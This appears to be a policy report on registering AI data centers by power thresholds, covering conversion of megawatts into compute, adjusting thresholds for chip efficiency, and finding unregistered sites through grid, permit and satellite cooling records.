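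If a training run achieved 40% of the hardware's peak speed (an illustrative assumption), the 50 MW facility in the worked example, running at 16-bit precision, would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 11 days and reach the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 in about 112 days. A site just below a 50 MW trigger could therefore train a model that both laws cover, even with chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

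### Newer chips in the same building

The simplest way to estimate the capacity of Nvidia's later generations is to scale up from the H100, a Hopper-generation chip. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post that relays figures from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, puts the gain in 8-bit computing per watt at about 47% from Hopper to Blackwell and nearly 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. Rubin therefore does about 2.7 times (1.47 × 1.83) as much 8-bit computing as Hopper with the same power.

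Google and Amazon design many of their own accelerators, so for these companies the table uses Epoch's estimates of IT power and computing capacity at whole sites. Epoch states capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed in an 8-bit format. Every row uses an assumed PUE of 1.2 and an assumed AI share of 80%. The last column gives the facility size needed to reach 10^20 FLOP/s, the figure in Executive Order 14110, calculated by solving the formula in reverse.

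| Hardware | H100-equivalents at 50 MW | 8-bit FLOP/s at 50 MW | Facility power for 10^20 8-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | 26,100 | 5.2 × 10^19 | 97 MW |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 38,400 | 7.6 × 10^19 | 66 MW |
| Nvidia Rubin | 70,300 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 36 MW |
| Amazon's New Carlisle site, March 2026 | 25,300 | 5.0 × 10^19 | 100 MW |
| Google's New Albany site, October 2025 | 20,600 | 4.1 × 10^19 | 122 MW |

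A 50 MW data center full of H100s has well below the federal figure for computing capacity, while one full of Rubin chips exceeds it.

The Blackwell and Rubin rows assume that the rest of the server draws as much power relative to the chip as it does in an H100 server. A drafter should replace these ratios with the rated power and speed of complete systems before writing a number into law. The Amazon and Google rows are slightly low by comparison because Epoch's IT power figure covers the whole IT load, not just the servers. Applying the same method to Colossus 1 gives 24,000 H100s, about 8% below the first row.

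Even among large sites that opened for AI work, the same power can support very different amounts of computing. Google's Papillion site had about 340 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power in August 2024, while Colossus 2 had about 1,160 in mid-2026. Some Chinese hardware also does much less computing per megawatt than the hardware at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, which runs the company's Ascend chips, at 7% of Colossus 2's. Horinger had reached 150 MW of IT power by February 2026, or 16% of Colossus 2's 946 MW. A conversion factor based on Colossus 2 would therefore overstate Horinger's capacity by more than a factor of two.

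These comparisons are rough. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It also derives most of its computing figures from power and the efficiency of the chips each company buys most, so those figures aren't an independent test of the formula.

The number format matters just as much when converting computing capacity back into megawatts. At 16-bit precision, 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 101,000 H100s and a 193 MW facility, twice the size in the table. Some proposed international agreements would regulate much smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten list one that would require licensing from 10^18 FLOP/s and another from 10^17. With H100s at 16-bit precision, those thresholds correspond to 1.9 MW and 0.19 MW, which are too small for a megawatt threshold to identify.

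### How fast efficiency is improving

The best-known estimate of how quickly AI chips are becoming more efficient comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs (Google's accelerators) had doubled every two years. Epoch compared the chips' peak operations per second per watt, and the performance figures in its hardware database come from manufacturers' datasheets. The result describes the best equipment a new site could install, and an existing site becomes more efficient only when its owner replaces the servers.

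Other figures are lower. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that the efficiency of GPUs for machine learning grew about 26% a year, doubling every three years. The SemiAnalysis ratios give a similar rate of about 28% a year, based on a gain of 2.69 times between Nvidia's introduction of Hopper in 2022 and Rubin in 2026. But that gain came in two uneven steps, and a forecast based on the first step alone would have badly underestimated the second.

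Epoch's site data suggests that computing capacity per megawatt grows closer to 40% a year. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, while the record for IT power has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth of about 43% a year in computing per megawatt. This is weak evidence, because Epoch assumed chip efficiencies to get most of the computing figures, and different sites sometimes held the two records. Both growth rates are also uncertain, ranging from 2.3 to 5.1 for computing and from 1.5 to 2.9 for power when Epoch varied its data to reflect possible errors.

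A range of 26 to 40% a year is reasonable for planning growth in computing capacity per megawatt. Growth in the speed of each chip is a separate measure, which Rahman puts at 36% a year for 16-bit operations in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. A chip can become faster by drawing more power, in which case a 50 MW building can run fewer of them.

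### What 50 MW would allow in three and five years

Blackwell is a sensible starting point for a projection because many operators have been installing it. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the B300, a Blackwell chip, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%. The table shows how much computing capacity a new facility just under a fixed 50 MW threshold could have, and how small a facility could be and still match today's 50 MW site.

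| | Efficiency grows 26% a year | Efficiency grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at 50 MW today | 38,400 | 38,400 |
| After three years | 77,000 | 105,000 |
| After five years | 122,000 | 207,000 |
| Power that matches today's site after three years | 25 MW | 18 MW |
| Power that matches today's site after five years | 16 MW | 9 MW |

An operator that filled the building with Rubin chips would immediately have 70,300 H100-equivalents, close to the three-year figure in the slower case. The projection is more useful as a guide to what many new sites will contain than as an upper limit for any single site.

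The table assumes 8-bit operations. Changing the format can sharply change the operation count even if the hardware stays the same. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles an H100's peak speed. If the same holds for a 50 MW Blackwell site, its capacity would be 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 7.6 × 10^19 at 8 bits and 1.5 × 10^20 at 4 bits. Only the 4-bit figure would exceed a 10^20 threshold. After five years of 40% annual growth, the three figures would be about 2 × 10^20, 4 × 10^20 and 8 × 10^20.

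Low-precision formats have driven a good deal of past progress in chip speed. Epoch AI found that the raw speed of GPUs rose only about 20% a year, and that reduced-precision formats and specialized circuits called tensor cores added the rest. Whether to count those extra operations depends on how usable they are for developers. A chip's peak speed at 4-bit precision matters little for a training run that needs 8-bit arithmetic, but it could matter a great deal for serving a finished model to users.

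Total processing performance, which Koopmanschap and Barten mention as an alternative to FLOP/s, avoids the problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840 with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 with 8-bit numbers, so an operator gains almost nothing by choosing one format over the other. The measure still rises as chips improve.

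Counting operations doesn't measure everything that makes newer hardware more useful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit computing capacity. A site used for agentic inference could become more capable than its megawatts or FLOP/s suggest.

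### Do growing sites solve the problem?

There is a good argument for keeping the threshold fixed. The largest AI sites are growing in power as well as efficiency, so a 50 MW threshold will continue to cover them. Large and small sites also have access to the same new chips. If both use them, efficiency gains don't change a 50 MW site's computing capacity relative to the largest site's, which depends only on their relative power.

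Epoch's records support this. At a PUE of 1.2, a site at a 50 MW threshold has 41.7 MW of IT power.

| Date | Largest AI site | IT power | IT power at a 50 MW threshold, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 MW | 18% |
| June 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 398 MW | 10% |
| December 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 626 MW | 7% |
| October 2026 | Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 4% |
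| May 2028, planned | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2% |

By this measure, a fixed threshold has become stricter. In 2024 an unregistered site could have nearly a fifth of the largest site's power, and now it can have about a twenty-fifth. Growth may slow, since the trend through Epoch's planned sites is closer to 1.5 times a year than 2.3, but Epoch calls five projected points weak evidence. Even at the slower rate, a 50 MW site would fall further behind the largest sites, as it will whenever their power grows at all.

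Comparing a site's computing capacity with that of the leading companies makes sense for a regulator concerned only with those companies. Such a regulator could raise its threshold over time to avoid registering sites that no longer matter to it. But the comparison is inadequate if some amount of computing is dangerous regardless of what the leaders have. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s in September 2024, when it was the largest AI site by computing capacity in Epoch's data. At 40% annual growth from the Blackwell baseline, an unregistered site just below 50 MW could match that in a little under three years. At 26%, it would take about four years.

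Koopmanschap and Barten's argument strengthens the second view. They expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for a given dangerous capability, so a threshold that covers the capability must fall over time even when it is stated in FLOP. A megawatt threshold would have to fall faster to account for better chips too. The EU and California already set thresholds as fixed totals of training operations rather than as a share of what the largest developers use. For a register meant to support laws like those, growth in the largest sites can't be relied on to keep the threshold current.

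The largest single site can also be a poor guide to the largest training run. Epoch notes that companies have linked several campuses into one cluster, though so far only below the frontier. Three 45 MW sites could each stay below a 50 MW threshold while together having as much computing capacity as one 135 MW site.

### Ways to keep the threshold current

Suppose a legislature had set a 50 MW threshold in 2022 because the smallest site it wanted to register was one with 50 MW of H100s. The table shows the effect different rules would have had by 2026, when Rubin arrived.

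| Rule | Threshold in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 50 MW |
| Indexed to Blackwell | 34 MW |
| Falls on a schedule that assumes 26% growth in efficiency | 20 MW |
| Indexed to Rubin | 19 MW |
| Falls on a schedule that assumes 40% growth in efficiency | 13 MW |

Under a schedule, the statute would list a lower threshold for each year. To offset efficiency growth of 26% a year, the threshold must fall by about 21% a year, and to offset 40% growth it must fall by about 29%. A developer planning a campus for 2029 would know which threshold will apply. But lawmakers could pick the wrong rate. In this example, the slower schedule ends close to the Rubin figure, while the faster one would have required registration from sites about 30% smaller than the legislature intended.

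A schedule for lowering the threshold also needs a minimum. At the faster rate, a 50 MW threshold would fall below 10 MW in about five years, and sites smaller than 10 MW are hard to detect. A lower threshold would also add more data centers to the register, and Pilz and Heim thought in 2023 that only a small fraction of those above 10 MW had large AI clusters.

**Revision by an agency.** An agency can adjust the threshold when a new chip generation outperforms the trend, as Rubin did. Texas already lets its utility commission set a threshold below the 75 MW in SB 6. NERC changed its draft threshold in under five months, which shows that revision can be quick. But it raised the number from 20 to 50 MW after comments on the draft, and an AI regulator would probably face similar pressure whenever it tried to lower its threshold. If the agency does nothing, the threshold becomes out of date.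 A statute could avoid that with scheduled reductions that take effect automatically unless the agency publishes a different number and its reasons.

**An index to the best chip on sale.** The law would fix an amount of computing, and the agency would calculate the matching megawatts each year from the most efficient accelerator available:

threshold = target FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per watt of the installed chip × PUE ÷ AI share

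Tying the threshold to the most efficient chip on sale follows the technology most closely, but the choice of chip can change the threshold a lot. In Epoch's 2024 comparison, the most efficient accelerator was Meta's MTIA, at 2.1 × 10^12 operations per second per watt, compared with 1.4 × 10^12 for the H100. Meta designed MTIA for its own use, so including it in the index would have lowered the threshold by a third for companies that could not buy one. The law would also need to set a minimum sales volume for a chip to count as "on sale", or the first few Rubin systems would lower the threshold for everyone. It would have to specify the number format and exclude sparsity, because otherwise who has to register could depend on a chipmaker's marketing figures.

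A megawatt threshold indexed to the most efficient chip will also cover sites with older chips and less computing capacity. At 19 MW, it would cover a facility with about 9,900 H100s, far fewer than the legislature had in mind. This error is tolerable because the rule only requires registration.

The register could add a second test, based on chips. Operators above a low power threshold would declare their accelerators, and only operators above a stated computing capacity would remain on the register. This would remove the site with 9,900 H100s. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a similar exemption for data centers with few AI chips, which operators would claim in their reports and inspectors would confirm. They warn that distributed training could let several exempt sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, jointly carry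 out a large training run. A site with 5,000 H100s would need just under 10 MW. To account for distributed training, the test should add up the chips an operator controls at all its sites.

The chip test should measure total computing capacity rather than the number of chips, because a limit of 10,000 chips would allow more computing every year as chips became faster. The power threshold would still need updating as chips became more efficient. If the chip test is 10^20 operations per second in an 8-bit format, a Rubin site can reach it at 36 MW, so under a 50 MW power threshold some operators who meet the test would not be asked for a declaration. A 20 MW threshold would cover these sites until chips became 1.8 times as efficient as Rubin, which would take about two years if efficiency grew 40% a year and two and a half if it grew 26%. A 10 MW threshold would last roughly four to five and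 a half years.

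## Finding facilities through grid, utility and permit records

Requiring sites above a low power threshold to declare their chips works only if operators respond. To find the ones that don't, a regulator can start with paperwork they filed for other reasons. Developers must disclose roughly how large a site will be to get zoning approval, a grid connection or permission to run generators.

### The records one campus leaves

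The table follows a typical American campus. The lead times are rough estimates that assume 18 to 36 months of construction, and the wait for a grid connection varies widely by region.

| Step | Who holds the record | What it contains | Time before operation | Can a regulator see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase and zoning application | City or county | Site boundary, buildings, sometimes a power figure | Two to five years | Usually public |
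| Connection request and load study | Utility, sometimes the grid operator | Location, peak megawatts, planned start date | Two to ten years | Usually confidential |
| Electric service agreement | Utility and customer, sometimes a state commission | Contracted megawatts and how they rise each year | One to four years | Often confidential or partly blacked out |
| Air permit for generators | State or local air agency | Number, size and fuel of the generators | One to two years | Usually public |
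| Approval to energize | Utility or grid operator | Megawatts cleared and the date | Weeks or months | Usually confidential for a single site |
| Meter data | Utility | Electricity use by hour or quarter-hour | None | Confidential unless the customer consents or a law requires disclosure |

The order can change. Some developers ask the utility about power before they buy any land.

A zoning file is often the earliest public sign of a project, but it describes the buildings better than the electrical load. Some local governments also require a "will-serve" letter, in which the utility confirms that it can supply the project. If the letter states a capacity, the regulator can get a megawatt figure from a file it has access to. AI Now Institute's *Oversight* criticizes Phoenix for requiring these letters without checking whether data centers keep to them after opening. The institute wants operators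 to publish their electricity use every month and disclose whether it exceeds the figure in the letter. An AI regulator could use those reports to spot a site growing past the threshold without needing confidential utility records.

The connection request provides the best early power figure but little other information. ARI notes that operators report peak demand at a single point of connection, so a campus with two connections may look like two smaller customers. Newer requests may contain more detail because in May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert, urging grid companies to collect detailed information on computational loads and reflect it in their connection requirements.

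Air permits are useful for estimating a data center's power capacity because most large data centers have backup generators. Suppose a permit application lists 40 diesel generators of 3 MW each, or 120 MW in total. If one in six is a spare, the operator plans to keep about 100 MW running through a power cut. This estimate of the site's capacity will be too high if more of the generators are spares, and too low if some of the training servers have no backup.

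### There is no single queue

No single grid queue lists every planned data center. Texas comes closest to having such a list, because ERCOT tracks requests from loads of at least 75 MW across most of the state. PJM has no interconnection queue for loads, according to PJM Inside Lines.

PJM's queue is for power plants and batteries. In late September 2026 it held 617 projects with a capacity of nearly 169 GW, according to PJM (2026), and storage was the largest group. A regulator that searched this queue for data centers would mainly find projects that could supply them with power.

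Requests to connect new load go to local utilities and transmission owners. In comments to FERC, PJM (2025) wrote that it would be "a significant development" if these companies could no longer handle these requests, and asked FERC to study the pros and cons before ordering grid operators to create load queues. Twelve utilities presented their proposed additions to PJM's demand forecast in September, and PJM posted the slides online. A regulator could start with these slides, but would have to ask each utility across PJM's 13 states and Washington, D.C. for the requests themselves.

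The AI Now Institute proposes that FERC keep a national database of planned data centers, with help from state commissions and regional grid operators. Until such a database exists, regulators will have to compile the list themselves.

### PJM's Large Load Registry

As recently as February 2026, slides from PJM (2026) said only that utilities "are encouraged" to report large changes that the forecast might miss. That summer, PJM's members considered about two dozen proposals to address a shortage of generating capacity. The only one to win the required supermajority included a voluntary registry to match large loads with new power plants. E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* reports that PJM's board rejected the proposal because it "would not provide sufficient assurance" of covering the shortage.

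The board chose a mandatory registry instead. PJM (2026) told its members in a July 31 letter that electric distributors would have to supply the information. FERC approved the registry on October 9, and it was due to start on October 12, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

Utilities report to the registry any customer, whether a data center or a factory, that needs 50 MW or more at a single site. The registry mainly records each facility's location, capacity supply, ramp schedule (how fast its load will grow) and other operating details, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. The American Public Power Association says the registry covers both existing and new loads.

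FERC rejected most of the plan that came with the registry. PJM had also proposed "bring your own capacity" rules and a service for new large loads that didn't bring enough capacity. These customers could connect, but in an emergency PJM would have their power cut before other customers'. FERC found that several provisions placed obligations directly on the large loads, which are mostly retail customers and therefore under state authority. It also found that the plan appeared to discriminate against them.

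The registry's reporting duty falls on utilities, which may be why it survived. An agency that tried to create an AI register through federal grid rules would be safer asking utilities, rather than operators, to report. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a law that puts the duty directly on operators.

The registry's main advantage for an AI regulator is that it doesn't depend on the data center's cooperation. An operator that ignored an AI register would still appear in PJM's registry if its utility reported it. But the regulator would have to filter out the factories, and none of the information T&D World lists as part of the registry would show which data centers run AI. Sites below 50 MW would also be missing.

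It is also unclear whether an AI regulator could see the entries. PJM planned to share them with states, utilities, regulators and the public as far as confidentiality requirements allowed. The sharing was partly meant to help states identify the customers covered by the emergency service, but FERC then rejected that service. As with NERC's registry, the law would have to grant the AI regulator access explicitly.

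### What PJM's November filing would change

Under PJM's November 16 filing, the registry would provide a baseline for each existing large load, and PJM would have to study any increase above it, according to Holland & Knight. If an operator wanted to expand a 60 MW site to 90 MW, the extra 30 MW would require a study and leave a dated record. An AI regulator with access to that record would learn of the expansion before it happened. If the operator instead kept the site at 60 MW and replaced its chips with faster ones, there would be no new record.

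The filing would also give PJM something close to a load queue, because PJM would study requests from large loads and generators together. The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* reports that this would cut the study period from two years to 12 months. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, has argued that the combined process could instead cause longer delays. If the plan works as intended, a regulator watching for new requests could have up to a year less warning.

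FERC's June order on large loads called for non-refundable application fees and for proof of readiness that gets stricter as a study advances, according to slides from PJM (2026). These terms should discourage the duplicate requests that inflate other lists. The Vanguard USA reports that PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, so a regulator that starts before then would still have to ask the utilities.

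### Confidentiality, code names and shell companies

Utilities usually treat a customer's load as confidential because competitors could use it to tell how fast the business is growing. Developers may also add nondisclosure agreements. The AI Now Institute proposes banning these agreements in proceedings before utilities and regional grid operators. If a ban proves impossible, it proposes denying developers that use them for their deals preferential rates or access to connection queues.

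The law could let the regulator see site-level utility data without making it public, under the same duty of secrecy as the utility. Alternatively, the regulator could send each utility a list of registered sites, and the utility could return the location and size of any other computing customer above the threshold. The regulator would then receive confidential data only about sites it had reason to ask about.

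A domestic regulator with the legal authority can order a utility to hand over grid data. A country checking a foreign rival has a much harder task. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that the country could obtain such data through espionage or use devices to measure activity on the grid.

Even when records are public, a search under the name of the company that will run the AI models could miss them. A developer might buy land through one shell company, apply for zoning under a project code name and sign the electricity contract through another affiliate. It may do this only to stop landowners from raising their prices or to keep its plans from competitors.

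Location is a better way to link the records, because a facility's zoning file, meter and generators must all be tied to the same piece of land or to neighboring pieces. Once the regulator has grouped the records by location, it can use ownership documents and organization charts to find the parent company. It may still have to ask that company which tenant uses the servers.

### Split authority and conflicting definitions

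In the United States, no single body controls all of these records. Cities and counties decide land use, and states regulate retail electricity service. According to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development*, FERC claims exclusive authority over how transmission companies study service for large loads, but in June it declined to settle who has authority over other parts of connecting them. A federal AI regulator with access only to FERC's records would miss many of the local contracts and permits.

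The bodies that keep records also define "large load" differently. FERC's definition in this table is the one it suggested in its June order (FERC, 2026). Maryland's comes from a state law, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Definition | Minimum size | Other conditions | A site it could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's suggestion | 50 MW peak | New customer at a single site, connected above 69 kV, not part of a co-location arrangement | A 200 MW data center that is already running |
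| PJM's November filing | 50 MW | A single location | Two related 40 MW sites a mile apart |
| New York grid operator's proposal | 50 MW | A single site, or sites within two miles that are also close together on the grid | Two related 40 MW sites five miles apart |
| Maryland law | 100 MW monthly demand | Load factor above 80% | A site with a 120 MW peak and a 90 MW average |

The last example fails Maryland's test because its load factor is 90 ÷ 120 = 75%. The definition is meant for setting electricity rates, where a steady load may deserve separate treatment. An AI regulator that copied the state's list of large-load customers would miss big clusters with uneven demand.

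FERC's exclusion of co-location arrangements matters even more. A co-located data center connects directly to a grid-connected power plant. FERC handles these sites under separate rules, but a regulator that requested only "large loads" under FERC's definition could miss a campus of several hundred megawatts. It would be safer to ask utilities to list every customer above a stated size, with separate fields for voltage, start date and type of connection.

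### The Energy Information Administration's survey

Grid, utility and permit records are still needed to find data centers because no national survey is known to have replaced them. Few operators answered the EIA's voluntary pilot. In April 2026 the EIA was planning a mandatory survey, but it is unconfirmed whether that survey has taken effect or what its final questions are. In its 2026 report, ARI still describes operators as not subject to any standardized reporting and urges Congress to direct the EIA to create a mandatory system.

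ARI compares the situation to the 1973 oil embargo. The federal government had relied on energy companies to report voluntarily, and it had no credible figures when the shortages began. Congress responded by creating an agency to collect the data, and that work led to the EIA.

A mandatory survey would improve national estimates but would help less with finding unregistered sites. The EIA can send a form only to data centers it already knows about, so it would need much the same list as the AI regulator needs. The law should let the two agencies share their lists. It should also specify whether the regulator can see individual answers, since statistical agencies often publish only totals.

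### Power generated on site

On-site generation is the biggest gap in grid records. It is unconfirmed how much of the data center capacity planned nationwide would use it, though legislative researchers in South Dakota describe it as common at the largest sites. The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge also encourages companies to add supply, with large electricity users promising to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need. Some of that generation will feed the grid, so the pledge alone doesn't show how many sites will generate their own power.

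The size of the gap depends on how the site connects:

- **Beside a grid-connected power plant.** The plant has its own connection record, which may lead the regulator to the data center.
- **With both a grid supply and its own generators.** The utility knows about the site but may record only part of its load.
- **With no grid connection.** The site can be missing from every utility and grid file.

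Under the November filing, PJM would let a retail customer subtract up to 50 MW of on-site generation from its grid use. A campus that used 95 MW and generated 50 MW could then appear to use 45 MW. If a register were based on the lower figure, a 50 MW threshold would miss the campus, even though it uses almost twice that much power.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider it relatively easy to conceal a site's power use by generating electricity off the grid. That is true if a regulator searches only utility records, but a large gas-powered site leaves evidence in three other kinds of record that the regulator could check.

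Large gas turbines usually need an air permit, and the application gives their size. The permitted running hours help show what the equipment is for. Generators limited to a few hundred hours a year are probably for backup, while turbines allowed to run all year could be the site's main supply. Permits can be late or disputed, as with xAI's turbines in Memphis.

**Gas connections.** A pipeline company or gas utility needs to know how much fuel a site will take, and a regulator can convert that amount into electrical power. If turbines turn 35% of the gas's energy into electricity, a steady output of 60 MW needs 60 ÷ 0.35 = 171 MW of gas. American gas contracts would list this as about 14,000 million British thermal units a day. A contract of that size for an unfamiliar company in a new industrial park would be worth investigating.

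**Equipment orders.** Turbine makers know their customers and delivery dates, but their order books are mostly private. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that public statements and private documents from data center suppliers could help reveal hidden sites. Customs records might show imported turbines or transformers, but they often identify the buyer without showing where the equipment will go.

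None of these records is complete. A site powered by solar panels and batteries would burn no gas, and a factory may have the same turbines as a data center.

### Searching the grid or tracking the chips

Scher and Thiergart list power-grid analysis as one way to look for undeclared data centers, but they would rely more on tracking AI chips through the supply chain. They argue that covert data centers may be hard to detect and that companies could spread a training run over many sites. Chips are also closer to the activity governments want to regulate, and they come from a small number of suppliers. They still recommend monitoring both chips and data centers.

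They are mainly about a well-funded government trying to break an international agreement. That government could order its own utilities to hide a site, whereas a company trying to stay off a domestic register would usually have to deal with an independent utility, an air agency and a local planning office. Grid and permit records should therefore work better within a country than between rival countries, at least for sites too large for an ordinary electricity connection.

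Chip records can also point to missing sites. If they show that a company owns 30,000 accelerators, but its registered sites have room for only 10,000, the regulator should ask the company where it keeps the other 20,000.

### Matching the records against a register

A regulator with a 50 MW threshold could search for missing sites this way:

1. Collect utility accounts, connection requests and service agreements of at least 15 MW, along with air permits for generators of similar total size. The lower limit would catch a 50 MW campus split evenly among three accounts.
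2. Add a map location and date to every record, and mark the site as planned, under construction or running.
3. Group records for the same or neighboring land. Then look within about two miles for sites with the same owners, officers or mailing address.
4. Add the grid contracts to any on-site generation that can run all year. Leave out backup generators, which replace the normal supply during an outage.
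5. Remove sites with a confirmed use other than computing, such as paper mills.
6. Compare the remaining sites with the register by location, and list those that are missing or much larger than their entries.
7. Ask each operator on the list for a declaration by a fixed date, and inspect the site if the operator doesn't reply or its answer conflicts with the records.

The table shows how this could work for an invented campus.

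| Record | Name on the record | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning application | Project Heron | None given |
| First electricity contract | Birch Land LLC | 28 MW |
| Second electricity contract | Larch Holdings LLC | 28 MW |
| Air permit for turbines that run all year | Birch Land LLC | 44 MW |
| Air permit for backup generators | Larch Holdings LLC | 120 MW |

The two electricity contracts (28 MW each) and the turbines (44 MW) all fall below the 50 MW threshold individually, but together they could supply 100 MW. The backup generators support that estimate, because their 120 MW capacity also leaves 100 MW when one-sixth is held in reserve. Even if the turbines were also backup, the two contracts would total 56 MW and the campus would still have to register.

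The regulator should repeat the search at least every few months, since a planned site can start running between searches. It should also keep unresolved cases open, because a developer that truthfully answers "not yet built" in March may have a working cluster by December.

Comparing two lists can also give a rough idea of how many sites are missing from both. Suppose 80 large computing sites appear in utility records, 60 appear in air permits, and 48 appear in both. The estimated total is 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100. The two lists together contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different sites, so about eight may be missing.

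This estimate assumes that a site's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. On-site generation violates that assumption, because a self-powered campus is less likely to appear in utility records and more likely to have a permit for large turbines. That would make the estimate too high. Operators who avoid both kinds of record would make it too low, and the regulator would need evidence other than records to find them.

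## Checking from outside with imagery and heat

A site that appears in no paperwork still has to get rid of its heat. Almost all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, mostly in the chips and the rest in the converters, batteries, pumps and fans. A site that draws 50 MW therefore gives off about 50 MW of heat, roughly the output of 33,000 household space heaters of 1.5 kW each. It has to remove that heat for as long as it runs, because servers overheat quickly without cooling.

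An operator must install enough cooling for the largest load the building is meant to carry, and much of that equipment has to be outdoors to release heat into the air. Epoch AI considers the chillers at a large AI site hard to hide for this reason. They are evidence of how much equipment the building could run, which is closer to connected load than to peak demand. A hall with half its racks empty has the same cooling units on its roof as a full one.

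### Counting fans

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group turns pictures of cooling equipment into a power estimate:

1. Analysts learn of a site from news, company announcements, social media or other databases. If they have only a rough location, they search the area in free satellite images. They knew that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, so they looked there for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon site in Indiana.
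2. They check for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and a substation.
3. They identify the type of cooling and count the units and the fans on each.
4. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating capacity to the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models.
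5. They convert the cooling capacity into power.
6. They compare the result with permits, company statements and any known chip counts.

The fifth step uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant must remove along with the servers' heat. Peak PUE is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT capacity.

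At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. The analysts could check this against a permit that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute equal one cooling-tower ton, or about 4.396 kW of heat, so the listed flow corresponds to 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 ≈ 211,700 kW, or 211.7 MW. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

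If the cooling overhead were 1.1 (an illustrative figure) and the peak PUE 1.2, the building could support 210.5 ÷ 1.1 = 191 MW of IT equipment and would have a total capacity of 230 MW.

Satellite images and permits can be used to correct each other. Epoch warns that backup generators sometimes have much less capacity than a site's peak load, and that this is increasingly the case at the largest AI sites. A regulator who relied on generator permits could therefore badly underestimate the power capacity of those sites. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of total power per building, based on cooling, chips and reported capacity. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

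### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI says real cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. TechSpot reports that fan speed is the main unknown. Epoch hasn't seen twofold errors in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, and in other cases they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value.

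The range of 77% to 118% partly measures how well the model fits the data used to tune it, which makes it weaker evidence of accuracy. Epoch's errors were larger at first, and it then tuned the model using the reference data. Some of the reference values are also estimates, such as IT power calculated from a number of chips. Epoch's published checks don't include a reading from a site's electricity meter.

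The spread can be wider at a single site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch's estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while its published capacity was 300 MW. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers.

Misidentifying the equipment causes the worst errors. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch's cooling model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside. This is a serious gap because Amazon is one of the largest builders of AI sites, and one such building can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

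A regulator could still use estimates this rough if it treated those near the threshold differently from the rest. Suppose the threshold is 50 MW of IT power, and 80% of estimates fall within Epoch's factor of 1.4, with errors equally likely in either direction. A site estimated at 70 MW has roughly a 90% chance of being above the threshold, because 70 ÷ 1.4 = 50. A site estimated at 36 MW has roughly a 10% chance. If an estimate fell between those figures, the regulator would have reason to ask the operator for records. The uncertain range would be wider for a threshold on total load, since Epoch usually has to assume the PUE as well.

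### What visible-light pictures resolve

Most satellite pictures of data centers record reflected sunlight, as ordinary photographs do. Their detail depends on how much ground each pixel covers. The third column of this table gives the area of one of the 5.5-meter fans in Omaha, measured in pixels.

| Sensor | Width of a pixel | Pixels per fan | What an analyst can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, free visible-light images | 10 m | 0.2 | Cleared land and new buildings |
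| Commercial visible-light satellite | 0.5 m | 95 | Cooling towers, generators and substations |
| Sharper commercial satellite | 0.3 m | 264 | Small fans on air-cooled chillers |
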